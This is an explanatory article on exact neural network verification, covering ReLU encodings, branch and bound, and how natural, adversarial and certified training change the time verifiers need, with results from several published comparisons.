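# Why certifiably trained neural networks are easier to verify exactly than naturally trained ones

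## Exact verification and three ways of training a network

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a given set, or finding an input on which it does not. Much of the research concerns whether image classifiers are robust to small changes in their input. A classifier that labels a picture correctly can mislabel it after a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Attack programs search for adversarial examples, but a failed search does not prove that there are none, because a better attack might have found one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points to several published defences that looked sound until new attacks broke them.

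Given enough time, an exact verifier, also called a complete verifier, either proves that no allowed change alters the network's answer or finds a change that does. The time it needs depends on the size of the network, the size of the allowed change and, to a surprising degree, the training method.

### The robustness question

The networks in this literature are mostly ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then replaces every negative value with zero:

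s_i = W_i r_{i−1} + b_i,  r_i = max(s_i, 0),  with r_0 = x.

Each coordinate of r_i is the output of one neuron, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative inputs into zero. The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. This description also covers convolutional layers, which are standard in image networks, because each is equivalent to multiplication by a matrix.

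The allowed inputs form a box around the original input x. For a perturbation radius ε, the box contains every x′ with |x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε for every coordinate j. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, a common choice is ε = 0.1, which lets each pixel change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, ε is often 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight steps on the brightness scale of 0 to 255.

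Let y be the right label and j a wrong one, and write f_y and f_j for their scores. The margin m_j(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) is positive as long as the right label beats label j. Robustness then becomes a minimisation:

m* = the smallest value of m_j(x′) over all x′ in the box and all wrong labels j.

If m* is positive, no allowed change can alter the answer. If it is negative, the x′ that attains it is a counterexample. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) note in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that a verifier needs only the sign of m*. It can therefore often stop long before it knows the exact minimum.

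Without the ReLUs, the margin would be a linear function of the input, and a computer could settle the question quickly with a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The ReLUs make the problem NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) credits the NP-completeness result to Guy Katz and colleagues.

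### Encoding one ReLU

Before the search begins, a verifier computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input s of every neuron, valid over the whole box. The fastest method is interval arithmetic. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, it combines each positive weight with the lower limit of the incoming value and each negative weight with the upper limit. For the upper limit, it does the reverse. Doing this layer by layer is called interval bound propagation, or IBP. IBP treats the incoming values as if they varied independently, so the intervals tend to become too wide in the deeper layers.

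The bounds l and u place each neuron in one of three cases. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on over the box, and the verifier can replace it with r = s. If u ≤ 0, it is always off, and r = 0. In both cases, the neuron is provably stable and its equation is linear. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to allow for it being either on or off.

Tjeng and colleagues turn the whole question into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. An unstable ReLU needs one such variable, a, and these constraints:

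r ≥ s,  r ≥ 0,  r ≤ s − l(1 − a),  r ≤ u·a,  a ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting a = 0 turns the last inequality into r ≤ 0. Together with r ≥ 0, this forces the output to be zero, and r ≥ s then requires s ≤ 0. Setting a = 1 gives r ≤ s and r ≥ s, so the output equals the input. The remaining constraints are slack in each case because s always lies between l and u. The encoding is therefore exact. A stable neuron needs no binary variable.

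If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program again, but the pair (s, r) can then lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is called a relaxation of the ReLU because it contains every input-output pair that the neuron can produce and also many that it cannot. Its area is u·|l|/2, so there is more room for impossible pairs when the interval extends far on both sides of zero.

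Whether a neuron counts as stable depends on the input, the radius and the method used to compute bounds. A neuron may stay on over the whole box even though its computed lower bound is below zero, and the verifier must then treat it as unstable. On MNIST networks, Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer by 128.5 per cent, while a tighter version overestimated it by less than 36.8 per cent. In the first two layers, the tighter version overestimated the number by less than 0.4 per cent.

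### Branch and bound

Most exact verifiers search by branch and bound. Mixed-integer programming solvers branch on the binary variables, while specialised verifiers branch directly on the neurons.

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box, with a relaxation in place of each unstable neuron. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and split the problem in two, one part with s ≥ 0 and the other with s < 0. The neuron is linear in each part.
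3. Compute new bounds for both parts and discard any part whose lower bound is positive. If any concrete input turns up with a negative margin, stop, because it is a counterexample.
4. Go on splitting the parts that remain until none is left.

A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows the steps at work. It has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two neurons, a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0). The output is −a − b, and the task is to prove that it always exceeds −5. Interval arithmetic puts the input of each neuron between −4 and 4, so both are unstable and each output can be as high as 4. The resulting lower bound is −8, which proves nothing. Now split on the first neuron. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the input of the second neuron cannot be positive, so b = 0 and the output is at least −4. The other half is the mirror image. One split has settled both neurons, and the search has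 looked at two cases where there might have been four. (The triangle relaxation does better still here. It gives a + b ≤ 4 at once, and no split is needed.)

In the worst case, the search has to fix every unstable neuron. Each full assignment leaves a linear program, and k unstable neurons allow at most 2^k assignments, so the number of unstable neurons can matter more than the total number of neurons. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need branching. The search usually tries far fewer than 2^k assignments, partly because it discards branches early and partly because, as in the toy example, one split can fix other neurons. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes this second effect as a significant saving.

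In practice, the search can be far smaller than the limit. Tjeng and colleagues verified a small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.1 that had on average about 121 unstable neurons per test image, which allows more than 10^36 assignments. Their solver explored 1.91 nodes of the search tree on average and 1,387 at most. For over 95 per cent of the images it explored none, because the bounds it computed beforehand were tight enough. The network's developers had trained it on computed bounds, so it is of the kind that is easy to verify.

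The choice of neuron to split on affects the speed considerably, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) is one of the latest attempts to improve that choice. A verifier can also split the input box itself. This works for networks with a handful of inputs, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls it inefficient for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. Computing the bounds faster also helps. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced the linear programs inside the search with a method that runs well on graphics processors, and cut verification times by up to three orders of magnitude. Even with these improvements, verification still takes exponential time in the worst case.

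### Exact and incomplete verifiers, build time and solve time

Step 1 alone is an incomplete verifier. It computes a lower bound on the margin and reports a proof if the bound is positive. If the bound is negative, the true minimum may be positive or negative, so the question stays undecided. On small MNIST networks that had not been trained for robustness, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best incomplete method could certify less than half of the true safe radius. For example, a network that withstood changes of up to 0.1 would be certified only for changes of at most about 0.05.

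In practice, the two kinds of verifier differ less than their definitions suggest, because an exact verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided. Wang and colleagues, for example, stop their search early and report the bound it has reached. The advantage of an exact verifier is that it can decide more inputs if given more time. Because some inputs remain undecided, papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust within the time limit. This is a lower bound on the true share of robust inputs, while the share that survives an attack is an upper bound.

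Verification time also has two parts: build time, spent computing l and u for the neurons, and solve time, spent on the main search afterwards. Extra build time can save much more solve time. Tjeng and colleagues begin with interval arithmetic and use slower linear programs only for neurons whose interval still contains zero. On the MNIST network above, build time was 3.44 seconds per image and solve time was 0.08 seconds. When they kept the same weights but computed the bounds for all possible images instead of for the ε-box, build time fell to 1.49 seconds per image (after a one-off computation of about an hour), but solve time rose to 56.47 seconds and the average number of nodes rose from 1.91 to about 650. Comparing only solve times can therefore mislead if one verifier spends longer computing its bounds.

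### Three losses

Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which one can write in terms of the margins:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), with the sum over all wrong labels j.

The loss falls as the margins grow. The three families of training differ in where, or how, they evaluate it.

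Natural training evaluates the loss at the example x itself. Nothing in it refers to the rest of the box.

A robust network should have a low loss everywhere in the box, so training should ideally minimize the worst-case loss L*, the maximum of L over all x′ in the box. But computing L* exactly is as hard as verification, and training would have to do it repeatedly. Practical methods therefore replace L* with a lower or upper bound.

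Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss L* from below. It runs an attack on the current network and evaluates the loss at the point x_adv that the attack returns. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the box. It then repeatedly moves each coordinate in the direction that raises the loss, returning the point to the box whenever it leaves. Since x_adv lies in the box, its loss cannot exceed L*. Other points in the box may have a higher loss, and training gets no signal from a weakness that the attack misses.

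Bound training takes the estimate from above. It computes a guaranteed lower limit for every margin over the whole box, with IBP or another incomplete verifier, and puts these limits into the formula in place of the margins. Smaller margins mean a larger loss, so the result is at least L*. In symbols, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, set it out:

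L(x_adv) ≤ L* ≤ L_ver,

where L_ver is the loss computed from the bounds. If L_ver drops below log 2, about 0.69, every term in the sum is below 1 and every margin limit is positive, which means that the training step has itself proved the network robust on that example. An adversarial loss of the same size proves nothing of the kind.

Most authors call this third family certified training, and some call it verified training. "Certifiably trained" and "bound-trained" describe the same networks. The name refers to the aim of the training, not a guaranteed result, so a verifier may fail on a certifiably trained network and may succeed on a naturally trained one. The family also includes mixtures of adversarial and bound training. De Palma and colleagues, for example, train on (1 − α)·L(x_adv) + α·L_ver, which is pure adversarial training at α = 0 and pure bound training at α = 1. Between these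 values, the mixture is not necessarily an upper bound on L*. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, therefore separate methods with a sound upper bound from those that only approximate the worst case, but count both as certified training.

All three losses can train the same architecture, with the same number of neurons and the same theoretical limit on the search, but verification can take seconds under one loss and time out under another. Mao and colleagues trained one convolutional architecture on MNIST for ε = 0.1 with several methods. After adversarial training with PGD, the network withstood a strong attack on 98.97 per cent of the test images, yet their exact verifier could not certify any of the first ten in 1,000 seconds each. After IBP training, the verifier certified 98.26 per cent of the test set. Better verifiers have not closed this gap. De Palma (2026), in *Learning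 Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still writes that verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in reasonable time. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write that hard verification problems are often infeasible within reasonable computing budgets.

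## How much instability and solve time differ between training methods

A timeout shows that a network is hard to verify, but not how hard. When Mao and colleagues' verifier timed out on an adversarially trained network after 1,000 seconds per image, it might have needed another minute or another year. Measuring the difference between training methods requires networks trained in more than one way on which a verifier finishes, or nearly finishes. Tjeng and colleagues ran one exact verifier on such networks over the MNIST test set at ε = 0.1, and reported each network's mean time per image, mean number of unstable neurons and search tree size. Two of the networks have the same architecture but different training, so this early measurement is still unusually clear.

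### Two networks with one architecture

The two training methods use the same small convolutional network, which has 4,804 ReLUs and consists of two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. One version uses bound training, which takes lower bounds on the margin from the dual of a linear program. Any feasible dual solution gives a valid bound, so training never has to solve the program exactly. The other version uses adversarial training with an eight-step PGD attack. Both are trained for ε = 0.1. The table also includes two networks of other sizes for comparison.

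| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out | Mean time per image | Mean search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, bound-trained | 4,804 | 121 (2.5%) | 6.57 | 3.52 s | 1.91 |
| Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 (11.4%) | 3.14 | 135.74 s | 750 |
| Large convolutional, bound-trained | 48,064 | 312 (0.6%) | 6.87 | 46.33 s | 8.18 |
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 400 | 55 (13.8%) | 4.77 | 3.69 s | 87 |

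The adversarially trained version of the small convolutional network has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons as the bound-trained version. Verifying it takes 39 times as long per image, and its search trees are 392 times as large on average. At these mean times, verifying all 10,000 test images takes about ten hours for the bound-trained version and nearly sixteen days for the adversarially trained one.

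The verifier has fewer wrong labels to check in the bound-trained version, as well as fewer neurons to split. Before the search, it drops any label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score, because the dropped label can never win. As the labels column shows, this removes an average of 6.57 of the ten labels in the bound-trained version, but only 3.14 in the adversarially trained one.

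This difference does not show up in attack results. PGD defeats the bound-trained version on 4.11 per cent of the test set and the adversarially trained version on 4.10 per cent, counting images that the network gets wrong without any change. The exact verifier puts the true figure at 4.38 per cent for the bound-trained version and between 4.21 and 7.21 per cent for the adversarially trained version. On unchanged images, the adversarially trained version is more accurate, with an error of 0.96 per cent against 1.89. The two versions therefore seem about equally robust, and the verifier spends the extra time trying to prove the adversarially trained version's robustness.

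The means also don't show that a minority of difficult images accounts for nearly all of the branching. The median number of search nodes is zero for both versions, so the verifier needs no branching on at least half of the images, even after adversarial training. At the 95th percentile, the bound-trained version still needs no nodes, while the adversarially trained one needs 3,529. At the 99th percentile, the figures are 1 and 20,195.

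Each cell is based on a single network, so the comparison doesn't show how much the numbers would vary if the same training procedure were repeated with a different random seed.

### Total time and solve time

Tjeng and colleagues describe the difference in verification time as two orders of magnitude. The means in their table differ 39-fold, which rounds to two orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale but is well short of 100-fold. These total times are also a poor guide to the difference in search effort because they include build time. For the bound-trained version, build time makes up all but 0.08 of the 3.52 seconds, so the total would barely fall even if the search took no time.

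The paper gives no such split for the adversarially trained version, but its other figures limit what the solve time can be. The verifier left 3 per cent of the images undecided after 1,200 seconds of solving each. If the mean counts these images at the time limit, they alone add 36 seconds to it, so the mean solve time lies between 36 seconds and the total of 136 seconds. That is roughly 450 to 1,700 times the bound-trained version's 0.08 seconds. The low end is close to the 392-fold difference in search nodes, so "two orders of magnitude" is a fair description of the difference in search, if anything a slight understatement.

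The time limit also lowers the total time for the adversarially trained network. If each undecided image had needed ten times the limit, the mean would have been about 460 seconds and the ratio about 130. The time those images would have taken without the limit is unknown, so the 39-fold ratio is best read as a minimum for this pair of networks on this verifier.

Solve time also depends on the verifier. Some earlier verifiers replaced the limits l and u in the ReLU encoding with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. An interval from −M to M always contains zero, so the encoding loses the information that a neuron is stable. When Tjeng and colleagues made this change for the bound-trained version, keeping the same weights, the mean solve time rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds and the mean number of nodes from 1.91 to 1,279. Build time rose to 4,465 seconds, and 3 per cent of the images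 timed out. The change also loosens the relaxation of unstable neurons, so lost stability cannot explain the whole slowdown, but having few unstable neurons clearly helps little if the verifier cannot use the fact that the others are stable.

Changing the underlying solver had a smaller effect. The verifier solves its mixed-integer program with a general-purpose solver, normally the commercial program Gurobi. On the bound-trained version, the mean time rose from 3.52 seconds with Gurobi to 18.92 with Cbc and 35.78 with GLPK, both free alternatives, and GLPK timed out on almost 4 per cent of the images. Absolute times from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same weights, and it is safer to compare ratios within one experiment.

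### Network size and radius

The large convolutional network in the table has ten times as many ReLUs as the adversarially trained small one, yet it takes only a third as long to verify. Only 312 of its 48,064 ReLUs are unstable. An adversarially trained network with 400 ReLUs takes slightly longer to verify than the bound-trained one with 4,804. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that solve time correlates more closely with the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of labels not yet ruled out than with the total number of ReLUs.

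The conclusion rests on a handful of networks, and even among these, the ones with more unstable neurons are not always harder to verify. The large bound-trained network has fewer unstable neurons than the small adversarially trained one, as expected. But it has far more than the 400-neuron network and still needs fewer search nodes than that network does. Training on bounds also does not guarantee fast verification. The slowest network in the comparison, at 312 seconds per image, had only 500 ReLUs and was trained on a different kind of bound, computed with semidefinite programs.

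Bound training kept the small convolutional architecture easy to verify at larger radii. Versions trained and tested at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 had between 116 and 173 unstable neurons, and the verifier decided every test image, taking five to seven seconds on average. But error on unchanged images rose from 1.89 per cent at ε = 0.1 to 26.13 per cent at ε = 0.4. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the same design with slightly more ReLUs had 371 unstable neurons and took 22 seconds. No adversarially trained network is available for comparison at these settings, so the measured ratio applies only to MNIST at ε = 0.1.

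The low count of unstable neurons also depends on testing the network at the radius it was trained for. Tjeng and colleagues took the small bound-trained network for ε = 0.1 and counted its unstable neurons at increasing radii. The count climbed steeply once the radius passed 0.102. Neither the 400-neuron adversarially trained network nor the one trained with semidefinite programs showed such a jump. Verifying the bound-trained network at even a slightly larger radius may therefore be much harder.

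### Filling in natural training

These results don't include natural training. The only naturally trained networks that Tjeng and colleagues describe have two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and they used them in a separate experiment on finding the smallest change that alters an answer. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) reports results for natural training with the same small convolutional design and the same verifier, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

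The paper mainly studies its own training method, which uses a regulariser called MMR. A ReLU network is linear within regions of the input space, and at the edge of each region some neuron switches on or off. MMR adds a penalty to the loss when a training example lies too close to the edge of its region or to the decision boundary. This pushes the network in a similar direction to bound training, although MMR is not bound training in the usual sense because it computes no bound over the box.

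Croce and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST with different weights on the penalty and checked 1,000 images at ε = 0.1. The networks trained with the penalty each took between 35 and 79 minutes in total, and the verifier decided between 99.3 and 100 per cent of the images. The naturally trained network took almost 2,000 minutes. Croce and colleagues report a 51-fold difference, but the ratio ranges from about 25 to 57 depending on which regularised network is used for the comparison.

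This factor is also a minimum. At 120 seconds per image, 1,000 images can take at most 2,000 minutes, and the natural network used nearly all of that. A longer limit would have produced a larger ratio. The paper's text puts the network's robust error, the share of images on which some allowed change produces a wrong answer, between 1 and 100 per cent. The verifier must therefore have proved no image robust and found errors on about ten, so the often-quoted detail that it certified 1 per cent of the images needs care. Those ten may be ordinary mistakes, since the network misclassifies 0.91 per cent of the full test set without any change.

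The 51-fold figure compares runtimes for naturally trained and MMR-trained networks. Any comparison with bound training has to use the share of images decided instead. Croce and colleagues tested natural, adversarial and bound training on one convolutional design and four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Their bound training uses the same linear-program dual as the network above. They counted an image as proved if either the exact verifier or the incomplete one from bound training could certify it, and as broken if any of several attacks or the exact verifier found a counterexample. The figures below are percentages, and all except test error refer to 1,000 test images.

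| Dataset and radius | Training | Test error | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Natural | 0.91 | 0 | 26.0 |
| | Adversarial | 0.82 | 0 | 97.0 |
| | Bound | 1.26 | 95.6 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Natural | 9.50 | 0 | 4.0 |
| | Adversarial | 11.54 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| | Bound | 21.73 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, 4/255 | Natural | 7.11 | 0.5 | 36.5 |
| | Adversarial | 6.84 | 19.0 | 51.5 |
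| | Bound | 15.56 | 63.4 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Natural | 24.63 | 0 | 9.0 |
| | Adversarial | 27.04 | 11.5 | 36.0 |
| | Bound | 38.91 | 52.0 | 1.4 |

The verifiers settled almost every image for the bound-trained networks. For the adversarially trained ones they left between 36 and 97 per cent undecided, although these networks stood up to attack about as well or better on every dataset except CIFAR-10. For the naturally trained networks they proved next to nothing. (The natural networks leave fewer images undecided than the adversarially trained ones only because attacks break most of the images.)

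One of the two verifiers computes the same bounds that bound training optimises, which gives bound training an advantage here that is unrelated to exact search. Bound training also reduces accuracy, with about twice the error of natural training on unchanged images from Fashion-MNIST and the traffic signs.

The gap varies with the architecture and the data, and a shallow network can narrow it but does not always do so. Croce and colleagues repeated the comparison on a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. On the traffic signs, the verifiers could prove 23 per cent of the images for natural training, 51.5 per cent for adversarial training and 67 per cent for bound training. On MNIST, the same architecture gave 0, 1 and 89.1 per cent.

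### How unstable is a naturally trained network?

None of these results include a count of unstable neurons for naturally trained networks. The closest measurement in Croce and colleagues uses the distance from an image to the nearest point where any neuron switches. If the decision boundary is closer than that, the network is linear up to the boundary, and a short formula gives the exact size of the smallest change that alters the answer. The share of test images for which this happens is a strict measure of stability, because an image fails if even one neuron switches at a smaller distance than the boundary.

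In networks with one hidden layer, the formula worked for 1.12 per cent of the traffic-sign images after natural training and 99.97 per cent after training with MMR. The shares were 0.37 and 11.22 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.02 and 0.20 per cent on MNIST. After natural training, then, some neuron nearly always switches before the answer changes. These switches are real, so tighter bounds cannot remove them. The distances are Euclidean (ℓ2), however, so they do not translate directly into unstable neurons over a box.

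For the convolutional networks, the share was below 0.1 per cent under both kinds of training, so full stability out to the decision boundary is evidently rare in them. Exact verification does not require full stability, since the bound-trained network of Tjeng and colleagues was easy to verify with 121 neurons still unstable.

All of the large speed differences so far were for box-shaped perturbations. When the perturbations formed a Euclidean ball instead, the exact verifier ran out of time in almost every case, and Croce and colleagues dropped it from that part of their evaluation. How easy a network is to verify therefore depends on both the verifier and the type of perturbation.

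### Two very different results for adversarial training

The two papers report very different results for adversarial training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues proved 92.8 per cent of the test images robust for their adversarially trained convolutional network. Croce and colleagues used the same architecture, radius and verifier but proved none of 1,000 images robust for theirs. Mao and colleagues later proved none of the first ten images robust, which is closer to Croce and colleagues' result.

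A likely reason is that Tjeng and colleagues added an ℓ1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, to the loss of their adversarially trained network (reported in an appendix). Croce and colleagues used no such penalty in their adversarial training. The penalty drives many weights towards zero, and Tjeng and colleagues found on another network that setting small weights to zero made verification faster.

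Croce and colleagues also allowed a tenth of the solving time, used a 40-step attack where the others used eight steps, and mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images in every training batch. The shorter time limit can hardly explain the whole difference, because at least half of the images in the earlier experiment needed no branching. Determining exactly how much the penalty contributed would require an experiment that removes only the penalty.

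If the penalty did help, the 39-fold ratio understates the difference between bound training and ordinary adversarial training, because the penalty had already made the adversarially trained network easier to verify. The same problem affects Tjeng and colleagues' claim that adversarial training alone is enough to make many more neurons provably stable in the 400-neuron network, since that network also had an ℓ1 penalty on its first layer.

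Adversarial training is compatible with easy verification. When Croce and colleagues combined it with MMR, the share of MNIST images that they could prove robust rose from 0 to 96.4 per cent, with none undecided, while error on unchanged images rose from 0.82 to 1.19 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the proved share rose from 11.5 to 45.8 per cent and error from 27.04 to 35.38 per cent. MMR rewards a network for being easy to check, which adversarial training alone does not do.

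### The CORA benchmark

These comparisons date from the early years of the field, when networks were small and solvers ran on ordinary processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent benchmark, CORA, named after the verifier whose developers proposed it. The developers deliberately gave every network the same architecture, seven layers of 250 ReLUs. They trained it on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, each time in three ways: standard training, IBP training and set-based training, their own method, which works with whole sets of inputs instead of single points. The last two aim to make verification easier. The benchmark has a short time limit to emphasize speed.

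This setup tests a dozen current verifiers on naturally trained and bound-trained networks across three datasets, so it could provide the comparison that the older work lacks. But the published results give only totals for each verifier and a runtime for each numbered instance, without identifying the network or its training method.

The benchmark has 180 instances. In 2026 the two best verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, each proved 25 of them, found counterexamples for 127 and left 28 open. Seven of the other verifiers proved between 19 and 24, so the small number of proofs is not due to one weak verifier. Bright, another entrant, proved at least one instance that both leaders left open.

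If the instances are spread evenly over the three training methods, standard training accounts for at most 60 of the 127 counterexamples, and at least 67 come from networks trained for robustness. It is unclear from the totals whether most of the 25 proofs also came from those networks, or how the 28 open instances are split among the methods. A high score on this benchmark mostly reflects success at finding counterexamples, many of which α,β-CROWN found in about 0.3 seconds.

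## Proving, refuting and timing out: when the comparison is fair

An exact verifier settles an input either by proving robustness or by refuting it with a counterexample. A proof has to cover every input in the box, but a refutation needs only one counterexample, which an attack often finds before the search begins. For that reason, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, regard inputs that are robust but hard to prove as the more informative test of a verifier.

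"Easier to verify" can therefore mean that a verifier proves robustness sooner, that it either proves or refutes robustness sooner, or that it times out on fewer inputs. All three tend to hold for bound-trained networks at the radius used in training. With naturally trained networks, a large enough box nearly always contains a counterexample, so a verifier can decide quickly and seldom time out without proving robustness.

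*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case with binarised networks, which a solver for logical formulas can verify because their weights and neuron outputs take only a few values. The solver checked one small convolutional network, with sparse weights but no defence against attacks, on 40 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255. It decided all 40, taking 0.003 seconds on average and at most 0.005, and proved none of them robust.

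ReLU networks can behave the same way. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that an adversarially trained network had shorter verification times at a radius of 0.3 because the verifier quickly found many of its properties violated. The same effect explains why verification left fewer images undecided for Croce and colleagues' natural networks than for their adversarially trained ones.

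### An invented example

Suppose a verifier checks the same 100 inputs on a naturally trained and a bound-trained network, with a limit of 100 seconds per input. For simplicity, every proof takes 1 second and every refutation takes 0.1 seconds. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Radius | Training | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Natural | 97 | 3 | 0 | 0.97 s |
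| | Bound | 92 | 8 | 0 | 0.93 s |
| Middle | Natural | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50.14 s |
| | Bound | 88 | 12 | 0 | 0.89 s |
| Large | Natural | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.10 s |
| | Bound | 40 | 44 | 16 | 16.44 s |

At the tiny radius, the times hardly differ, and the verifier proves more inputs robust for the natural network because that network makes fewer mistakes on unchanged inputs. At the middle radius, the bound-trained network has more proofs, fewer timeouts and a much lower mean time. At the large radius, the verifier decides the natural network's inputs 164 times as fast as the bound-trained network's and never times out, but it proves none of them robust. Comparing only the mean times at this radius would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that natural training makes networks easier to verify.

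Averaging over the proofs alone doesn't solve the problem. At the middle radius, the mean time per proof is 1 second for both networks, because the average excludes the natural network's 50 timeouts. With real data, the inputs proved within the time limit are probably the easiest ones, so this average makes the network with more timeouts look easier to verify than it is.

The overall mean, like the 39-fold ratio in the earlier comparison, depends on the time limit. Xiao and colleagues count every timeout as 120 seconds in their mean solve times, but they gave their adversarially trained comparison network 3,600 seconds per image and checked only the first 100 images. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* reproduces their mean solve time of 37.45 seconds and timeout rate of 24.1 per cent for a large MNIST network at ε = 0.3. At 120 seconds each, the timeouts contribute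 about 29 of those 37 seconds, so the mean mostly reflects the chosen limit.

A more useful figure is the number of proofs divided by the number of inputs that the verifier has not refuted. This excludes inputs on which the network is known to be wrong or vulnerable. In the example, it gives 10 out of 60 for the natural network at the middle radius and 88 out of 88 for the bound-trained one. Some undecided inputs may have counterexamples, so the figure is a lower bound on the share of robust inputs that the verifier proved.

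For Croce and colleagues' results on traffic signs, the calculation gives about 1 per cent for natural training, 27 per cent for adversarial training and 99 per cent for bound training. On CIFAR-10, the shares are 0, 24 and 97 per cent. The advantage of bound training in these experiments therefore does not come only from having more robust inputs to prove. It remains after accounting for the fact that attacks had already removed most of the natural network's images.

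### Slow refutations

Refutation can be slow when an attack misses a counterexample and the exact search has to find it. Tjeng and colleagues could measure how often this happens because their verifier decided every test image for several bound-trained networks. For the small convolutional network trained and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22 per cent of the MNIST test images, while the true figure was 48.98 per cent. PGD therefore missed a fifth of the vulnerable images, compared with about 6 per cent at ε = 0.1.

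PGD missed counterexamples most often when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the box. If only a small part of the box is near a counterexample, an attack that starts from a random point is less likely to find it. Tjeng and colleagues also compared networks trained for different radii, and found that PGD succeeded less often on those trained for larger radii, even when the nearest counterexample was equally far away. Training therefore affects how much computation refutation takes, as well as proof.

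Binarised networks show a larger effect, probably because their step-like neurons provide little useful gradient for an attack. One small MNIST network, adversarially trained for ε = 0.1, withstood PGD on 70.68 per cent of the test images at ε = 0.3. The exact solver proved only 25.45 per cent robust and timed out on 0.01 per cent. It therefore found counterexamples that PGD had missed for nearly half of the test set.

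### The radius used in training

A comparison at one radius can also favour a network that was trained for that radius. Tjeng and colleagues varied the radius for their small bound-trained network to find out how it could have so many stable neurons around each image and still tell the classes apart. The number of unstable neurons jumps just past 0.102, only 2 per cent beyond the training radius. Many neurons must therefore have bounds that stay on one side of zero across the training box but cross it when the box is slightly larger.

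The two other networks in this sweep, one adversarially trained and one trained on semidefinite bounds, showed no such jump. This contrast is limited evidence about training methods, because the three networks have different architectures and none is naturally trained. The adversarially trained network was trained with attacks of size 0.15, so there was little reason to expect a threshold at 0.1. The network trained on semidefinite bounds was meant for 0.1 and still has no jump there, which suggests that training on a bound does not always produce one. The sweep also reports only counts of unstable neurons, not solve times, so it doesn't show how much slower verification becomes past the threshold.

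The versions of the small convolutional network trained for larger radii show the link to the training radius more clearly, since their counts stayed similarly low in the larger boxes used to train them. Each count applies to a network at a particular radius, so a low count may rise if someone later wants a guarantee for a slightly larger radius.

Liu and colleagues similarly criticise training methods that reduce instability by penalising computed neuron bounds, because the bounds shift when the radius changes and verification can become less efficient. Their own method encourages neurons to keep the same state at an image and at a nearby point chosen to disturb those neurons, and they report that its benefits last across several radii.

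Solve times are available for the binarised networks but not for the sweep, although all the binarised networks had adversarial training. For the small MNIST network trained at ε = 0.1, mean solve time rose almost 180-fold, from 0.0004 seconds when verified at ε = 0.1 to 0.0713 seconds at ε = 0.3. For the same architecture trained at ε = 0.3, it rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0006 seconds. At ε = 0.3, the solver also proved 66.42 per cent of images robust for the second network, against 25.45 per cent for the first. The paper suggests that networks trained for larger changes respond less to their inputs, which may let the solver learn simpler rules about how neurons depend on one another. It also notes that such training usually makes the weights sparser. Each result comes from a single run.

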